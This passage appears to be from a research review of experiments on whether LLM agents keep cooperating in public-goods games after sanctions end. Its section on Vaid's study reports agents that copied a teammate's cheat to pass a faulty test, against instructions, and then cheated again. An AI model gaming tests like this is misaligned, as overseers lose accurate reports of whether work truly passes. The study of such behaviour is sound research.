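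Some models don't respond to peer punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the standard four-player game with six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, and punishment did not raise contributions. These models would therefore have no increase in cooperation to retain after punishment was withdrawn.

Without punishment, contributions in Teo's games rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, while in the human data they fell by 0.91. If researchers remove a sanction and have no control group, they could mistake a rise like this for a benefit of the sanction. In human experiments, they can mistake the decline for harm the sanction caused.

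Other models start from almost no cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models in four social dilemmas and found that, without a mechanism to support cooperation, they mostly defected, often 100 percent of the time. An experiment that withdrew sanctions from these models could therefore detect a lasting benefit but not lasting harm.

### The closest designs to a removal phase

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents sharing a resource and switched punishment off after step 15. Cooperation then collapsed. These agents followed fixed formulas and copied the strategies of more successful agents, without using a language model, so the collapse follows from those formulas. The study also included language-model agents, but it did not put them through a removal phase.

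Yehia and colleagues report that enforcement had no lasting effect in their simulated town, where language-model agents had to escape a fire. Agents broke traffic rules 5 percent of the time near a traffic officer and 65 percent of the time far from one. The next day, commuters broke the rules 4 to 9 percent of the time, about as often as commuters in a version that never had officers. But the fire was out by then, so agents had little reason to break any rules, and a lasting effect of the officers would have been hard to detect.

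In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a removal phase in a public-goods game, but they removed cooperative group members instead of a sanction. They put 972 agents into groups of ten, some with one or two bots that always contributed everything. Over ten rounds, contributions tended to fall in groups without bots, held roughly steady with one bot and rose with two. Each agent then played a single game with "9 new strangers" and no bots.

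Overall, having played with bots did not significantly change what agents gave in this last game. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had played with two bots and seen every member's contribution, but this was one of many combinations that Hu and colleagues tested. They conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without internalizing a norm.

The experiment's design made this result likely. Before the last game, the experimenters erased all the information the agents could use except a short summary of their beliefs. A person would start that game still remembering the previous ten rounds.

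### Copying a cheat, and cheating again

Experiments on cheating provide stronger evidence that past experience can carry over. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to cheat to pass the tests.

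When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding to the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized cut copying from 96 percent to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that the record both implies that cheating is allowed and shows agents how to do it. If so, a penalty can remove the implied permission, but agents can still see the method.

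One of the experiments resembles a removal design, but it removed a bad example rather than a sanction. After the first problem, agents received a second one with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on the agent still having the earlier conversation in its context.

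Cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, where the record labelled nothing as accepted, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

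### Past rounds in the context, or changed weights

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any text. Its context is the text it reads before giving a particular answer, such as the rules and the results of earlier rounds. In the games and the cheating experiments above, the weights stayed fixed while the agents played, so whatever an agent "learned" from a sanction was in its context.

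If an experimenter deletes the context from the sanctioned rounds after the sanction ends, the model is the same as it was before the sanction began, so the retained share must be zero, apart from chance. If the context stays, the agent can still read that everyone contributed under a fine and that the fine has ended. Any lasting effect depends on how the agent responds to that text, and an operator can remove the effect by starting a new conversation.

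Training can change a model's behavior in ways that persist in new conversations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) trained some copies of a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, and others on good advice and secure code. They then put both kinds into three simulations, including a shared fishery, and told them all to follow the same written norms. The copies with the bad training broke the norms substantially more often, although nothing in their training concerned fishing.

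This shows that changes to the weights can affect cooperation in unfamiliar settings. It doesn't show that penalties during training would make a model cooperate after they end, because Ye and Steinhardt changed the examples the models learned from, not the penalties. A direct test would train two copies of one model in the same public-goods game, with a fine for only one of them, and then have both play without a fine or any mention of one.

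### What each human mechanism would require

Beliefs about others can sustain cooperation after a sanction is withdrawn only if an agent forms expectations from past rounds and acts on them. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tested this with four small models that had 10 tokens a round. After each round, they asked every agent how much others typically contribute and how much one ought to contribute. They estimated that an agent that gave 4 tokens but answered 8 to both questions would give about 1.5 tokens more in the next round.

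Muralidharan and colleagues warn that these answers aren't direct evidence of what the model represents internally. Asking the questions also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, because each agent's answers became part of its next prompt. Researchers running a removal experiment would need to ask the control group the same questions.

Teo found that the largest model he tested gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token it was told others gave, much like human conditional cooperators. Because contributions didn't decline over repeated rounds, he concluded that the models don't update their beliefs during a game. But agents can update their beliefs without contributions declining. If identical agents each give 4 tokens plus 0.6 for every token the others give on average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will stay there even if every agent updates its beliefs after each round.

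For a sanction to damage trust, an agent would also have to discount contributions that others made under a fine. The experiments above didn't test this, but it would be easier to test in AI agents than in people. A researcher could show two copies of an agent the same generous contributions, mention a fine to only one of them, and have both continue playing without a fine. If the copy that read about the fine gave less, the agent would be treating enforced cooperation as weaker evidence of goodwill.

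To show a habit, an agent would have to continue its own earlier pattern after the reason for it has gone. The repeated cheating in Vaid's experiment looks like a habit, but the agents may have reused a method that worked or treated the earlier acceptance as continuing permission. Human habits also come from repeating one's own actions, whereas the agents copied a cheat more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84 cases) than when it appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

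If language-model agents keep cooperating after a sanction ends, what looks like habit might also come from their instructions alone. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents with the role of "reluctant cooperator" defected at first and cooperated after being punished, but the researchers had assigned them that strategy. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that language-model agents tended to stick to the norm in their starting instructions.

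Crowding-out requires a motive that the sanction could weaken. The models in *CoopEval* seem unlikely to show it, since they mostly defected and their explanations almost never mentioned trust or social welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are better candidates, because in the games that Seyedin and colleagues ran, both gave about half their tokens without a manager or any chance to talk. They could have given out of something like concern for the group, or by imitating how people play such games. In either case, a sanction might reduce their giving.

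Researchers could test for crowding-out by having agents fill in Fischbacher and Gächter's table before and after a fine, and comparing their answers with those of agents that never faced the fine. If the model's weights were fixed, the original answers would return in a new conversation. A loss of motive could persist in every later conversation only if the model had been trained under the fine, and none of these experiments included such training.
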